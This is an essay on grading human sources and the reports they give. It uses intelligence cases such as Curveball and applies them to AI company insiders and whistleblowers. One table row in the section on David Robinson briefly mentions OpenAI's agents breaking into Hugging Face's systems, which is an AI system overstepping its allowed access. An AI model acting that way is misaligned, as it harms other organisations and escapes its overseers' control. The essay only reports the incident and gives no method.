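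The letter and number correspond only loosely to a likelihood ratio and a prior. A likelihood ratio needs two probabilities, and a letter does not separate how often a source reports true things from how often the same source would report false ones. The number mixes prior belief with new evidence, which Bayes' rule keeps separate. As Tucker points out, the independent confirmation behind a 1 is new evidence, while grades 3 to 5 depend on how well the report fits what the grader already believed.

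He connects this to two kinds of intelligence failure. Before the Iraq war, analysts believed trusted sources who described mobile weapons laboratories, without giving enough thought to how implausible the laboratories were. In 1973, Israeli intelligence kept to its existing view and ignored human sources who warned that Egypt planned to attack.

Tucker also objects to basing reliability on a source's past record. Most sources have made too few comparable reports to calculate a meaningful percentage. An adversary can also build a good record by supplying many true but trivial reports before one important lie. Even a long and honest record can be uninformative. If a source comments only on matters where the claim was 80% likely to be true anyway, and would make the claim regardless, 80% of its reports will be true but the likelihood ratio will be 1.

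Tucker's alternative relies mainly on agreement between independent sources. Suppose two people who have never communicated are each asked for a seven-digit number, and both say they are only guessing. The chance that two random guesses would match is one in ten million. If the numbers do match, they must have a common origin, unless both people picked something familiar, such as a taxi company's number. Neither person is a reliable source, but their agreement is strong evidence. Agreement on a yes-or-no question is much weaker evidence, and by Tucker's count it would take at least seven such sources to bring the chance of coincidence below 1%.

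This is why he wants analysts to ask for details. Two engineers who independently say that a test "was rushed" could both be expressing a common complaint. If both say that managers cancelled the same three experiments on the same afternoon, their agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Details from a single source are more likely to mislead. The Iraqi defector known as Curveball gave German intelligence an elaborate account of mobile weapons laboratories, and the German and American services believed him partly because it was so elaborate. How much such details should change confidence depends on whether a mistaken or lying source would have come up with them. Tucker argues that extra detail should lower confidence in an uncorroborated story, because a more specific claim has a lower prior probability. This is too simple, because an unlikely claim can still be believable once it is reported.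 A newspaper that prints a winning lottery number is believable even though that number was very unlikely to win, because a misprint would probably have produced a different one.

Tucker's full procedure has three stages. Analysts first ask whether the agreeing accounts have a common origin. They then trace how the information travelled, to rule out collusion or a single person behind several channels. Finally, they compare explanations of what the common origin was. In his example, two agents separately report that a country has bought aluminium tubes. Their agreement establishes the purchase, but not whether the tubes are for rockets or nuclear centrifuges, and a third agent who saw the same delivery would not settle that question. Two engineers could likewise establish that a test was short, but not why.

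A single source's report can raise belief in a claim above the source's own reliability. Tucker mistakenly argues that it can't, and so that one source can only pass knowledge on, while several can create it. Suppose a reader starts at 50% and hears the report from the original engineer, who would make it 80% of the time if the claim were true and 10% of the time if it were false. The odds rise from 1:1 to 8:1, which puts the probability at 89%, above her 80% reliability. Tucker's argument assumes that the overall chance of hearing the report is never lower than its chance if the claim is true. Here the overall chance is only 45%, because the engineer would rarely make the report if the claim were false. A single source with a low rate of false reports can therefore be enough, though independent confirmation is still very valuable.

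### Counting the same doubt twice

In 1962, Cuban refugees reported seeing objects resembling medium-range missiles near Havana. Zlotnick suggests that an analyst may have distrusted these reports because he already thought the Soviet Union would not be so foolish as to send missiles. Photographs later showed that it had. Such an analyst would have judged the reports by the belief they should have tested.

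Grading can make this worse, because the grader and the reader may both apply the same doubt. Suppose both start out thinking there is only a 10% chance that managers cut the test. After hearing the engineer, the grader correctly calculates a new probability and marks the report "47% likely to be true". The reader mistakes this for a measure of the evidence alone and combines it with the original 10%. The resulting odds are 8/9 × 1/9, or 8/81, so the reader's probability falls slightly, to 9%, even though a fairly good source has supported the claim.

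The Admiralty Code makes it easy to count prior beliefs twice, because its number partly measures how well a report fits with other information. A reader who knows nothing about the subject can reasonably rely on the grader's sense of what is plausible, but one who knows the same things as the grader should not mark a 4 or a 5 down again for being surprising. Samet's proposal to give each report a single probability carries the same risk, unless the grader states which prior beliefs the figure includes. Icard's rule, which starts with the number and uses the letter to adjust it, counts the prior once, provided the reader doesn't apply the same doubts again to the result.

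An editor can estimate how strongly a report supports a claim by adapting a device that Zlotnick used for another purpose. The editor asks the grader: "If you had thought this claim was a coin toss, how likely would you think it now?" When the prior odds are even, the revised odds equal the likelihood ratio, so an answer of 89%, or odds of 8 to 1, means a ratio of 8. Each reader can then multiply their own prior odds by 8. A reader who began at 10% ends at 47%, and one who began at 30% ends at 77%.

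Doubts about the source belong in the grade. If the engineer describes a calendar that only another team could open, that is a reason to question her access and lower her likelihood ratio. The thought that respectable companies don't cut safety tests isn't about her in particular, so it should lower the prior instead. Likewise, if a claim is about something unprecedented, that should lower the prior, perhaps to far below 10%, rather than the grade.

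### Are the numbers invented?

One objection is that nobody knows whether an engineer would make a false accusation 10% of the time. Zlotnick describes how the CIA debated this. Critics said analysts would never agree on exact figures. Supporters replied that analysts disagree just as much when they use words, but less visibly. The critics answered that a typical analyst thinks in words and finds it very hard to put a figure on a belief. The supporters pointed out that people do so whenever they accept a bet.

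Legal scholars have had a similar dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*, scholars now commonly use likelihood ratios to measure the relevance of trial evidence, but critics since Laurence Tribe in 1971 have questioned whether anyone can assess the probability that a person is liable, and whether calculation dehumanises the verdict.

The supporters are right that words and letters contain guesses too. Icard cites a study by Johnson in which officers' interpretations of "probable" ranged from 10% to 99%, and of "improbable", the label for grade 5, from 0% to 70%. A grader who writes a B has also estimated how often the source is wrong, and the reader has to guess that estimate. This shows that letters are no better founded than numbers, but the numbers may still be inaccurate, and a figure such as 47% looks more exact than a B.

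Schweitzer, who favoured the method, called the values "educated guesses" and warned against reading too much precision into them. His office's studies correctly indicated that the wars in question would not break out, so they couldn't show whether the method would have warned of one. He also found that analysts occasionally adjusted their figures to get the result they wanted, though less often once their names were removed from the charts. But the written figures often let colleagues trace a disagreement to a particular piece of evidence.

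Tucker replies that exact figures are unnecessary when the gap between explanations is wide enough. That works for two strangers who give the same seven-digit number, but much less well for a single insider. If the engineer's chance of making a false claim is 5% instead of 10%, the reader's final belief should be 64% instead of 47%, and if it is 20%, the final belief should be 31%. Changing the starting belief from 10% to 5% or 20% has about as large an effect, giving 30% or 67%. Lowering the chance that she would speak up if the claim were true from 80% to 60% has little effect by comparison, reducing the final belief from 47% to 40%.

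The estimate for this engineer's report is therefore somewhere between a third and two-thirds, or wider if both guesses are shaky. The range is still useful because it helps an investigator see which guess can be improved. It is hard to find out how often AI companies cut safety tests, but the engineer's former colleagues may know whether she has made accusations before, whether those were true, and whether she saw the calendar herself.

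## How do intelligence services vet a human source?

Vetting, which American officials also call asset validation, means checking who a source is, what access the source had, how the source got the information and whether earlier reports held up. In the engineer's case, it would include asking her former colleagues about her. Without vetting, a letter grade is little more than the grader's impression.

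Collectors and analysts usually share the work. Collectors meet the source, or deal with whoever does, and can check the source's identity, job and motives. Analysts read the resulting reports and can judge whether a story is consistent, technically possible and plausible for someone in the source's claimed position, but they usually can't tell whether the source really holds that position.

### The checks, one at a time

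Collectors first check the source's identity by comparing their name, documents and life story with records, and by talking to people who should know them. This can expose an impostor or an invented job title, but a source whose name and job are real can still lie.

Intelligence services then check whether the source had access to the facts in the report. A collector can ask which building the source worked in, when and with whom, and compare the answers with staff lists or photographs. These checks often show only that the source was nearby, not what he or she saw.

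Next, collectors trace how the information travelled. The Independent's *Intelligence on Iraq's WMD* (2004), an edited version of Lord Butler's review of British intelligence on Iraq, lists the review's questions for this stage, beginning with whether everyone along the chain quoted the informant properly. Reports often arrive second- or third-hand, and an interpreter or case officer who doesn't understand the technology can accidentally change them. Tracing the chain can reveal hearsay presented as observation, or several reports that share one origin. It doesn't help if the first person in the chain lied, and services often cannot reach that person.

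Collectors and analysts can also test the source against facts they already know, for instance by asking questions they can already answer. Careless liars fail this test, but a careful one can learn the right answers from published material, and an honest source will fail if the service is wrong about the facts.

Analysts then compare the report with other intelligence, such as photographs, intercepted messages and other people's accounts. Agreement counts for much less when the accounts share an origin. In an example from Butler's review, an agent reports that a factory has started work, and a satellite image shows trucks moving around it. The image doesn't confirm the report if the agent had simply seen the trucks too.

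Services can review a source's past reports, unless he is reporting for the first time. The review can catch repeated errors if someone has found out which reports were true. It can also show a suspicious change, such as a source who has less to say after getting what he wanted.

The service also checks whether a hostile government or political group is telling the source what to say. The source's contacts, money and travel may reveal this. This check won't catch a source who lies for private reasons, and a report may be true even if the source has ties to a group with a stake in it.

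If a source turns out to be unreliable, the service should recall that source's earlier reports and warn everyone who used them. This limits the damage only if the service can find the assessments that relied on those reports.

### Curveball

Curveball was an Iraqi defector and chemical engineer who told an elaborate story of mobile biological weapons factories. By early 2000 he was talking to Germany's Federal Intelligence Service, the BND, which passed its interviews to the Defense HUMINT Service, the US military's agency for human sources. That agency had distributed almost 100 reports from him by September 2001.

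Defense HUMINT did not try to vet him. Its officials saw the agency as a "conduit" and thought validating a source was the analysts' job. CIA analysts examined his story and found it technically plausible and consistent with older intelligence. They could do little to check the man himself because the BND would not let Americans question him. The BND said he would refuse to speak to them and didn't speak English.

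One American did meet Curveball, in May 2000. Curveball claimed to have been present at a biological agent accident that killed several colleagues, and the meeting was meant to find out whether he had been exposed to such an agent or vaccinated against one. The result was inconclusive. The American noticed that Curveball seemed to have a hangover and spoke excellent English. The hangover was weak evidence about his story, but his English was a better reason for concern because it contradicted what the BND had said about him.

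Stronger evidence against Curveball's account emerged in 2001, when images showed a wall across the route he said trailers used to enter and leave a site. CIA analysts discounted the images, speculating that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive American intelligence. This was possible, since Iraq had deceived weapons inspectors before. But the analysts explained other failed searches the same way, which left almost nothing that could count against his claim.

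In autumn 2002, a CIA division chief had lunch with a representative of Germany's BND. By the division chief's account, the representative said that Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator, and that the BND would deny these doubts if asked about them in public. The division chief passed the warning on but thought it was "no big deal" because he assumed the CIA had other good sources.

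In October 2002, the US intelligence agencies told policymakers with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, and cited multiple sources for the claim that it had mobile factories to make them. Those sources were a man code-named Curveball and three others, who had each supplied one report. The CIA had already judged one of the three to be a fabricator, and another took back his story a year later.

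The same estimate called Curveball "credible". The word apparently meant only that the factories he described were technically possible, but a policymaker would naturally have read it as a judgment of Curveball himself. In the Admiralty Code's terms, that reader would have mistaken the information's number for the source's letter.

That December, a CIA operations officer argued at a meeting that nobody had properly vetted Curveball. She said he had become less helpful after receiving the equivalent of a US green card, and that the supposed corroboration showed only that he had been to the places he described. An analyst replied that his reports were detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source, and the analyst prevailed. The operations officer later said she took her concerns to the head of CIA operations, who told her that judging Curveball was a matter for analysts. He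 did not remember the meeting but agreed with the principle. The collectors had therefore left the judgment to analysts, who could not make it from the reports alone.

Secretary of State Colin Powell used Curveball's claims in a speech to the United Nations on February 5, 2003. The division chief says he warned John McLaughlin, then the deputy director of central intelligence, before the speech. McLaughlin denies knowing that the material came from a likely fabricator and says he would never have permitted its use if he had known.

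After the invasion, CIA analysts learned that Curveball's employer had fired him in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began there. Travel records showed he was abroad in 1998, when the fatal accident supposedly happened. When the CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall. The CIA then concluded that he had made up his story, probably to gain asylum, and the agencies recalled all his reports. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had directed him, so a check for outside direction would probably have cleared him.

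It would be unfair to expect the CIA to have found all this before the war, when it could hardly interview his old supervisors in Baghdad. But it knew about the wall, and it could have told policymakers that no American had questioned him about his claims.

The error also affected judgments about Iraq's chemical weapons, about which Curveball had claimed no inside knowledge. An analyst told the presidential commission on the failure that much of the confidence about those weapons came from confidence about Iraq's biological ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*.

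### A recall that failed

The fabricator among the three supporting sources came to American intelligence through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that opposed Saddam Hussein. Vetting worked in his case. Defense HUMINT first interviewed him in February 2002 and within months issued a notice that he was a fabricator.

However, it did not recall his report or attach the notice to it, so analysts had to remember the notice and recognise which report it concerned. By July they were using his claims again, and the claims later appeared in the October estimate and Powell's speech. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the notice attended two meetings to check the speech, but said nothing because he didn't realise that the passage came from that source.

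Defense HUMINT later began reissuing a fabricator's reports with the warning attached, but this still doesn't attach the warning to every assessment that drew on them. In 2005, US agencies had no system for tracking which finished papers relied on which sources.

### The British chains

British intelligence had also relied on Curveball, through another country's service. Butler's review found a different problem from the one the Americans found. It concluded that a correct account of what he had said would not have supported the judgment that Iraq had recently produced stocks of biological agent. Five senior BND officials made a similar complaint about the Americans in the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*, saying they had warned that Curveball never claimed to have made germ weapons or to have seen anyone else do so. These officials had a reputation to protect,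 and their account is hard to reconcile with his story of an accident during a production run. Still, both explanations may be partly right, because a source can lie and the people who relay the lie can exaggerate it.

Long chains also affected other sources of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service (SIS). The government had published a claim that Iraq could use some chemical and biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. The claim came from a sub-source, someone who reported to SIS through another source. According to the Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003*, SIS first met him only after the war, and then came to doubt him. A ministerial statement in Hansard (2004) records that the head of SIS then wrote about the results of its further investigation to the parliamentary committee that oversees it.

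In September 2002, another new source appeared to confirm that Iraq was producing chemical and biological weapons. One of the source's reports mentioned glass containers of chemical agent. Someone pointed out to SIS that chemical munitions don't normally contain glass, and that the film *The Rock* had shown nerve agent in glass spheres. SIS acknowledged the resemblance in April 2003 but saw no reason to dismiss most of the material. When SIS eventually interviewed the supposed sub-source, he denied providing the information, and SIS withdrew the reports in July 2003.

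SIS kept the source so secret that technical experts at the Ministry of Defence did not see an important report from him before the government relied on it, which prevented one of the most useful checks. The sub-source's denial does not entirely settle the matter, since some Iraqis may have had good reasons after the war to deny having helped the British. But SIS had no other way to verify the report.

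Butler attributed the British failures partly to long reporting chains, to pressure for intelligence that led SIS to trust untried agents, and to agents who were reliable on their own subjects but speculated when SIS asked about others. He gave these more weight than reliance on exiles with their own agendas, which he did not consider a major cause. Budget cuts in the 1990s had also weakened the staff who checked agents. The UK Government's response, *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005), reports that SIS appointed a full-time senior officer to oversee the quality of its reporting and the evaluation of its sources. The intelligence agencies also agreed on standard terms for describing sources.

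A claim can still be credible with only one source, and Butler's review rejects the idea that single-source intelligence is always suspect.

### Describing a source in words

Readers need to know what vetting found and which checks could not be done. In the United States, Intelligence Community Directives (ICDs) 203 and 206 set rules for telling them. Both were first issued in 2007, and the current versions date from 2015. Neither requires an Admiralty grade.

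ICD 203, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015), directs analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources. It also directs them to separate the probability of an event from their confidence in the evidence. "Likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%, and analysts may not put a probability term and a confidence level in the same sentence. An analyst can therefore judge an event likely while admitting that the evidence is thin.

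ICD 206, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires a "source descriptor", a short written account of what affects a source's quality or credibility. This may cover the source's access, motivation, possible bias and expertise, whether anyone has validated the source, and how old the information is. Analysts who substantially change a descriptor that came with an intelligence report must indicate and explain the change. This makes it harder for a warning about a source to get lost when other documents draw on the report.

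A policymaker could have learned much more about Curveball from an honest descriptor than from the word "credible" or a reliability grade of C. In October 2002, the descriptor might have read: "Asylum seeker who claims to have worked on mobile weapons factories. A foreign service interviewed him and has refused us access. We have not confirmed his role, and images contradict his description of one site."

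ICD 206 also strongly encourages, but doesn't require, a summary of all the sources behind an assessment. The summary should explain which sources matter most and which really support or contradict each other. In the mobile factories case, it would have shown that one man supplied about 100 reports and all the other sources together supplied three.

Describing a source in words can also mislead readers. After the argument in December 2002, a CIA memo stated that US intelligence had judged Curveball credible "after an exhaustive review". A useful descriptor lists the checks that were done, so that the reader can see which ones are missing.

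The directives were written for secret intelligence, but they also cover public sources, and analysts may write their own descriptors for many of these. A note that an engineer worked on the test team until March and has shown no documents is close to a descriptor. Under ICD 206, the descriptor would also include possible motives, such as a pay dispute with the company. The public would probably never see an official descriptor, because agencies must remove sourcing information before they release an assessment.

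### True reports that officials set aside

Fritz Kolbe was an official in the German foreign ministry who hated the Nazis. In August 1943, he travelled to Bern, in neutral Switzerland, with copies of secret telegrams. The British turned him away. He then went to Allen Dulles, who ran the American intelligence office there, and became one of the most valuable Allied sources of the war.

The suspicion was reasonable, because a stranger who offers secret papers may be working for the enemy even if the papers are real. American counterintelligence officers also feared that the Germans wanted Dulles to send the telegrams to Washington word for word, which could have helped them break his code. But the Americans kept seeing Kolbe while they checked him. British codebreakers compared his telegrams with messages they had intercepted and found that they matched. Even so, Washington treated his material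 cautiously for months.

In 1950, during the Korean War, Chinese Nationalists in Taiwan reported that Communist China was moving troops towards Korea. American intelligence officers discounted such reports as self-serving, since the Nationalists wanted the United States to fight the Communists. In October, Chinese troops entered Korea in large numbers. South Korean forces soon captured some of them, but American commanders still underestimated how many had come.

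The officers were right about the Nationalists' motive but concluded too much from it. Even if the Nationalists would have reported troop movements whether or not there were any, their report would have been uninformative (a likelihood ratio of 1), which is no reason to think China was staying out. A suspect source can also indicate where to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the source's honesty, such as aerial photographs or prisoners.

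### Guarding against both errors

The Curveball case shows that accepting a false report is dangerous, and the Kolbe case shows that rejecting a true one is too. A service that only raises its standard of proof will accept fewer false reports but also reject more true ones.

Suppose 100 strangers approach a service, and 20 of them have true information. If the service accepts anyone with a detailed and plausible story, it might accept 18 of those 20 and 40 of the other 80. If it also demands a document, it might accept only 8 from each group. The stricter rule would keep out 32 more strangers without true information, but also 10 more who have it. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

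Better evidence can reduce both errors. If the service interviewed all 100 in person and checked their jobs, it might accept 19 of the truthful strangers and only 15 of the others. These invented figures show why direct access to Curveball would have been more useful than a general rule to distrust defectors, which would also have kept out honest ones.

An intelligence service doesn't have to decide at once whether to believe a report. It can circulate the report clearly marked as unverified, say what would confirm or refute it, and keep looking. A report that would require urgent action if true may deserve a quick check even if it is probably false, but it may still be far too weak to justify a war or a public accusation.

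Intelligence services sometimes overcorrect for past mistakes. American intelligence underestimated Iraq's biological weapons before the 1991 Gulf War, and the analysts who later believed Curveball were partly trying not to repeat that mistake. Butler saw the same habit in Britain, where past underestimates influenced later assessments more than past overestimates did. An editor might likewise respond to a scandal over a false accusation by demanding more proof than an honest insider could ever provide.

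These cases don't show how often warnings are true. Historians remember Curveball and Kolbe because the mistakes were serious and the truth eventually came out. Few people write about false reports that an officer correctly rejected, or true ones that a service checked and used routinely. To estimate how often a type of source is right, a service would need to count all its reports from such sources, including the ones it rejected, and find out what really happened in each case.

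## What reliability grade would an AI company insider get?

Most AI company insiders would get an F, because they speak publicly only once and a grader has no earlier reports to check. The F is correct under the Army's rule but is almost no help to readers deciding how far to trust a particular insider.

### Why the letter is F

Having a good job doesn't show that a source has reported accurately before. Curveball was a chemical engineer, and his knowledge probably helped him make a false story convincing. A B implies a history of valid reports, so a grader who gives one to an unknown engineer because she seems serious is claiming a history that doesn't exist.

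Repeating a claim doesn't create a record either. An engineer who tells five interviewers that managers shortened a test has still made only one claim. To build a record, she has to make separate claims, and someone has to find out whether each one was true.

Establishing a source's reliability takes a long time, as Laplace's rule of succession shows. Suppose a grader starts with no idea how often a source will be right, and the source is then right *s* times out of *n*. The chance that the next report is right is (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). With no reports, this is 1/2, which reflects only the grader's lack of information. One correct report raises it to 2/3 and three raise it to 4/5, but reaching 90% takes eight correct reports in a row. Few insiders will ever make eight claims that outsiders can check. The formula also treats all reports as equally hard to get right, so a source could reach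 90% by reporting only obvious things.

### What to write beside the letter

A short descriptor, like the ones American intelligence agencies attach to their sources, can supply most of what the F leaves out. It should start with the insider's job, team and dates of employment. Former colleagues or the company can confirm these, and the company has no reason to exaggerate a critic's importance. The team often matters more than the title, since some AI companies call many of their engineers and researchers "member of technical staff". The dates show which events the insider could have seen.

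For each claim, the grader should then ask how the insider knows it. "I ran the test", "I read about it in a company chat" and "a friend told me" describe different kinds of access, and one interview may contain all three.

Technical competence matters when a claim depends on interpretation. A recruiter can reliably report that half of a safety team resigned, but probably can't judge whether the team's tests were well designed.

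Documents can support both halves of the grade, so a grader must not count them twice. An insider who has the test calendar probably had access to the test, and that access belongs in the note on the source. The dates in the calendar are evidence for the claim, so they should affect only the credibility number. The insider also chose which documents to show and may have left out a later version.

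An insider's willingness to speak under their own name is modest evidence of honesty, because former colleagues can then contradict them publicly. Willingness to testify is stronger evidence, since lying under oath is a crime, although a general offer to testify carries little risk until somebody accepts it. Unwillingness is weak evidence of dishonesty. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found that fear of retaliation had weighed against speaking in over 40% of their cases, and all of those whistleblowers eventually spoke.

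A grader should also ask whether the insider raised the problem inside the company first. Half of the whistleblowers in that study did. An email to a manager from months before any public dispute makes it less likely that the insider invented the complaint after falling out with the company.

### Reliability depends on the subject

Suppose a researcher works on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text. She makes 15 claims about her company to a reporter. Nine of her ten claims about training prove true, but only one of her five about the board of directors does. Overall she was right on 10 of 15, or 67%, which might earn her a C. That grade would understate her reliability on training and greatly overstate it on the board.

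An insider could be accurate about training runs and often wrong about the board without ever lying, because she saw the training runs herself and only heard about the board over lunch. A former board member might have the opposite record. Some of the British agents in Butler's review were also less reliable when they passed on what others had told them.

Grading an insider separately on each subject would help, but only if the subjects are broad. If the grader divides training into chips, data and software, each subject has only a few reports behind it, and the researcher's grade moves back towards an F. An insider's record can probably support only a few broad subjects, such as technical work, safety testing, money and senior decisions.

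Some insiders state the limits of their knowledge. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, talked to Fortune (2024) about a wave of departures from the company. He said he could not speak for all his colleagues and offered only a suspicion about why they left. A grader should record that as a suspicion, even if later articles repeat it as a fact.

### David Robinson

On October 3, 2026, *The Atlantic* published an essay by David Robinson on why he resigned from OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the essay from TechCrunch's report. Robinson wrote that he had spent three and a half years at the company and that its culture was broken. He argued that OpenAI's method of releasing products and fixing problems as they appear guarantees periodic failures, and that the failures are growing as AI systems become more capable.

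His identity and job are well established. Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026) reports that he led transparency work on the safety team, but credits Bloomberg for this. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) is also a Bloomberg story, so the two count as one source. OpenAI itself provides better confirmation. Ведомости's Russian news item *Руководитель направления по безопасности OpenAI ушел в отставку* (2026) cites Business Insider, which learned from an OpenAI representative that the head of safety systems transparency had left.

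The details of his work there are less certain. 新京报's *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (2026), which carries a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, says that by his own account he oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches and helped draft OpenAI's framework for handling risks. 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* (2026), a Chinese commentary, says he led the drafting. A grader should check this against the essay, because a translator can easily turn "helped" into "led". The commentary also describes a two-and-a-half-hour delay in stopping a training run after an alarm, but doesn't make clear whether that detail came from Robinson.

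The table estimates his access to the subjects he wrote about, and to one other that readers might expect him to know about. Most of the estimates are inferred from his job.

| Subject | Likely access | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How OpenAI prepared its launch safety reports | Good | He says he led the work |
| Whether the safety staff had enough time | Good for his own team | He worked to the same deadlines |
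| How well tests measure a model's values | Fairly good | His reports described such tests, though other people probably ran them |
| Culture across the whole company | Partial | He saw some teams closely and others hardly at all |
| How OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI startup Hugging Face | Unclear | It depends on whether he saw the internal investigation |
| Why the board or executives made particular decisions | Probably poor | His known duties didn't include these decisions |
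| Care taken at other AI companies | Poor | His known experience of AI companies is at OpenAI |

The last row matters because Robinson didn't limit his criticism to OpenAI. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI firms in general aren't being "nearly careful enough". Jacob Coxon has better access to compare AI firms because he worked as a researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning.

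Robinson was careful to write only that he "never encountered a colleague who had experience making airplanes fly safely", or running nuclear reactors or helping the financial system grow safely. He is an excellent source on the people he met, but his claim is weaker evidence about the company as a whole. Suppose he knew the backgrounds of 6% of the staff, spread evenly across the company. If OpenAI employed five such experts, there would still be about a 73% chance that he had met none of them. If it employed 50, the chance would be under 5%. His experience would be good evidence that OpenAI did not employ a large group of these experts, but not that it employed none. It is stronger evidence about the safety team, where he would have been most likely to meet them.

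He disclosed that he had hired a public relations firm, and wrote that the decision to speak out was his alone. He wanted either to get the essay noticed or to have help with the reaction, and an honest critic could have either motive as easily as a dishonest one. He also oversaw safety reports for launches that he now thinks the company rushed, which could tempt him to blame the culture for his own decisions. But he described his former colleagues as smart and hard-working, and admitted that perhaps he should have stayed and fought for change, so revenge was probably not his main motive.

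新智元 also notes that on September 10 he was advertising for a safety transparency editor to join OpenAI. He may have changed his mind within a month, or he may have been doing a routine part of his job while already planning to leave, and a grader could ask him which.

In a social media post, J. Nathan Matias (2026) called Robinson one of the wisest and most principled people he knows. This is some evidence that Robinson believes what he wrote. It doesn't change what information he had access to, and a friend is likely to be generous.

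Robinson's grade is an F because the press accounts describe no earlier claims of his own that outsiders have checked. The 12 safety reports count mainly toward OpenAI's record, since the company issued them in its own name and other employees presumably contributed to them. There is little doubt about Robinson's identity or his competence on safety reports, but that isn't enough for a B without a record of checked claims.

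A reader could learn more from an F with a short description of the source than from a B. The entry might read: "F. The source is a named former head of safety transparency at OpenAI, which confirmed the departure. They worked there for three and a half years and had left by October 2026. They have first-hand knowledge of launch safety reports and the team behind them, but no known access to board decisions. They have hired a PR firm. No internal documents have been seen."

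### An engineer who is suing

In June 2026, Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, sued xAI and SpaceX. According to iTech Post's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Allegedly Being Fired* (2026), Kim alleges that he repeatedly warned xAI's leaders about risks from its chatbot, Grok, and that they fired him for it. He had not proved these claims in court when the article appeared, and xAI had not publicly answered them in detail.

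Kim could win money if he is believed, so his complaint will naturally include the facts that help him and leave out those that don't. He also takes a legal risk, but its size varies from statement to statement. In American courts, plaintiffs usually don't have to swear to a complaint, and defamation law largely protects them from being sued over what it says. Judges can punish baseless allegations, but the complaint is still closer to an ordinary public accusation than to testimony. If Kim later answers questions under oath, with xAI's lawyers holding his old emails, those answers will deserve more weight.

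He is a good source on what he told his managers, when he told them and how they replied, but a weaker one on why they fired him, since they may have discussed it without him. iTech Post cites a Reuters report that he was due to discuss some of his concerns internally before his employment ended. A calendar could confirm that timing, which would make retaliation more likely, though managers could have already decided to dismiss him for another reason.

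The court's decision may not reveal whether Grok was unsafe. The usual question in a retaliation case is whether the employer punished a worker for raising a concern that the worker reasonably believed, so Kim could win or lose regardless of whether he was right about Grok. A settlement would leave open both whether Grok was unsafe and whether Kim's employer retaliated against him.

Kim also gets an F unless he has a track record as a source that the press hasn't mentioned. The note beside the grade should mention the lawsuit, his first-hand knowledge of his own warnings, and whether the grader is relying on the complaint, sworn testimony or a news report about either.

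### The anonymous source in a news story

Employees have good reason to want anonymity. Bot Mutiny mentions reports that, shortly before Robinson's resignation became public, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. But when a source is anonymous, readers have to rely on the outlet's vetting.

This puts them in much the same position as the CIA analysts who read about Curveball without meeting him. Even if the outlet is careful and honest, it may pass on a false story.

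The clearest solution is to give two letters, for example "outlet B, source F". The outlet's letter should depend on how its earlier stories from anonymous insiders turned out, because a newspaper that reports company earnings well can still be careless with leaks. Even this record is hard to measure, because many claims can't be checked. Suppose an outlet has published 40 claims from anonymous AI insiders. Outsiders could later check 20 of them, and 16 were right. The outlet's accuracy on the checked claims is 80%, but if only half of the other 20 were right, its overall accuracy is 65%.

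The outlet's description of the source also helps. "A current employee who attended the meeting" shows what access the source had, while "a person familiar with the matter" could be an executive, an investor or a rival's lawyer. A vague description is only a weak reason for suspicion, since the reporter may be protecting someone the company could otherwise identify.

### Money and grievances

An insider's personal interests affect their reliability but don't determine it. An employee who owns shares in the company has a financial reason to praise it, so their praise is weak evidence and their criticism is stronger. A former employee who now works for a competitor has the opposite incentive.

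A grievance makes a false accusation more likely, but a true report can also cause a grievance. In Beri and Baker's sample, between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. A grader who marked down everyone with a grudge would have marked down most of these people, often for a grudge that the retaliation caused. So it is important to find out whether the grievance came before the first report. If Kim has a dated email warning about Grok from before his relations with xAI soured, his dismissal is a poor reason to doubt that he was concerned at the time.

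Mixed motives are common too, and an insider who wants compensation may also want to prevent harm. At least 87% of the whistleblowers in the sample appeared to have a moral motive, and financial incentives played some part in 27% of cases.

### Can past whistleblowers supply a starting rate?

Knowing how often insiders' accusations turn out to be true would give readers a starting point for judging a source with no track record. Beri and Baker's dataset looks promising at first. They randomly selected 30 cases from 1978 to 2020, across 15 industries, from public lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. They used interviews, news reports and academic work to record 58 facts about each case.

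But the sample can't provide an accuracy rate, because it contains only whistleblowers whose reports succeeded. If 1,000 insiders make accusations, 300 are right, and 30 of those 300 become famous, a list of famous whistleblowers will contain 30 people who were right and nobody who was wrong. The list would look the same if 900 had been right. Beri and Baker acknowledge this problem. They wanted to help governments design a whistleblower office for the AI industry, not to measure accuracy.

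The same gap makes it risky to use the dataset as a profile of a reliable source. For instance, at least 90% of the whistleblowers knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. To turn that into a likelihood ratio, a grader would also need to know how many mistaken or dishonest accusers seemed to have the same knowledge. Likewise, only 13% of the sample reported anonymously, but this doesn't show that anonymous sources are unreliable. Beri and Baker suspect that named whistleblowers make better news stories and so end up on the lists.

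Data from internal company hotlines come closer to a usable rate because they include the reports that investigators reject. NAVEX, which sells hotline software, publishes annual figures on the share of reports its customers substantiate. In the early 2020s, the typical customer substantiated a little over 40% of all reports, with a higher rate for named reporters than for anonymous ones.

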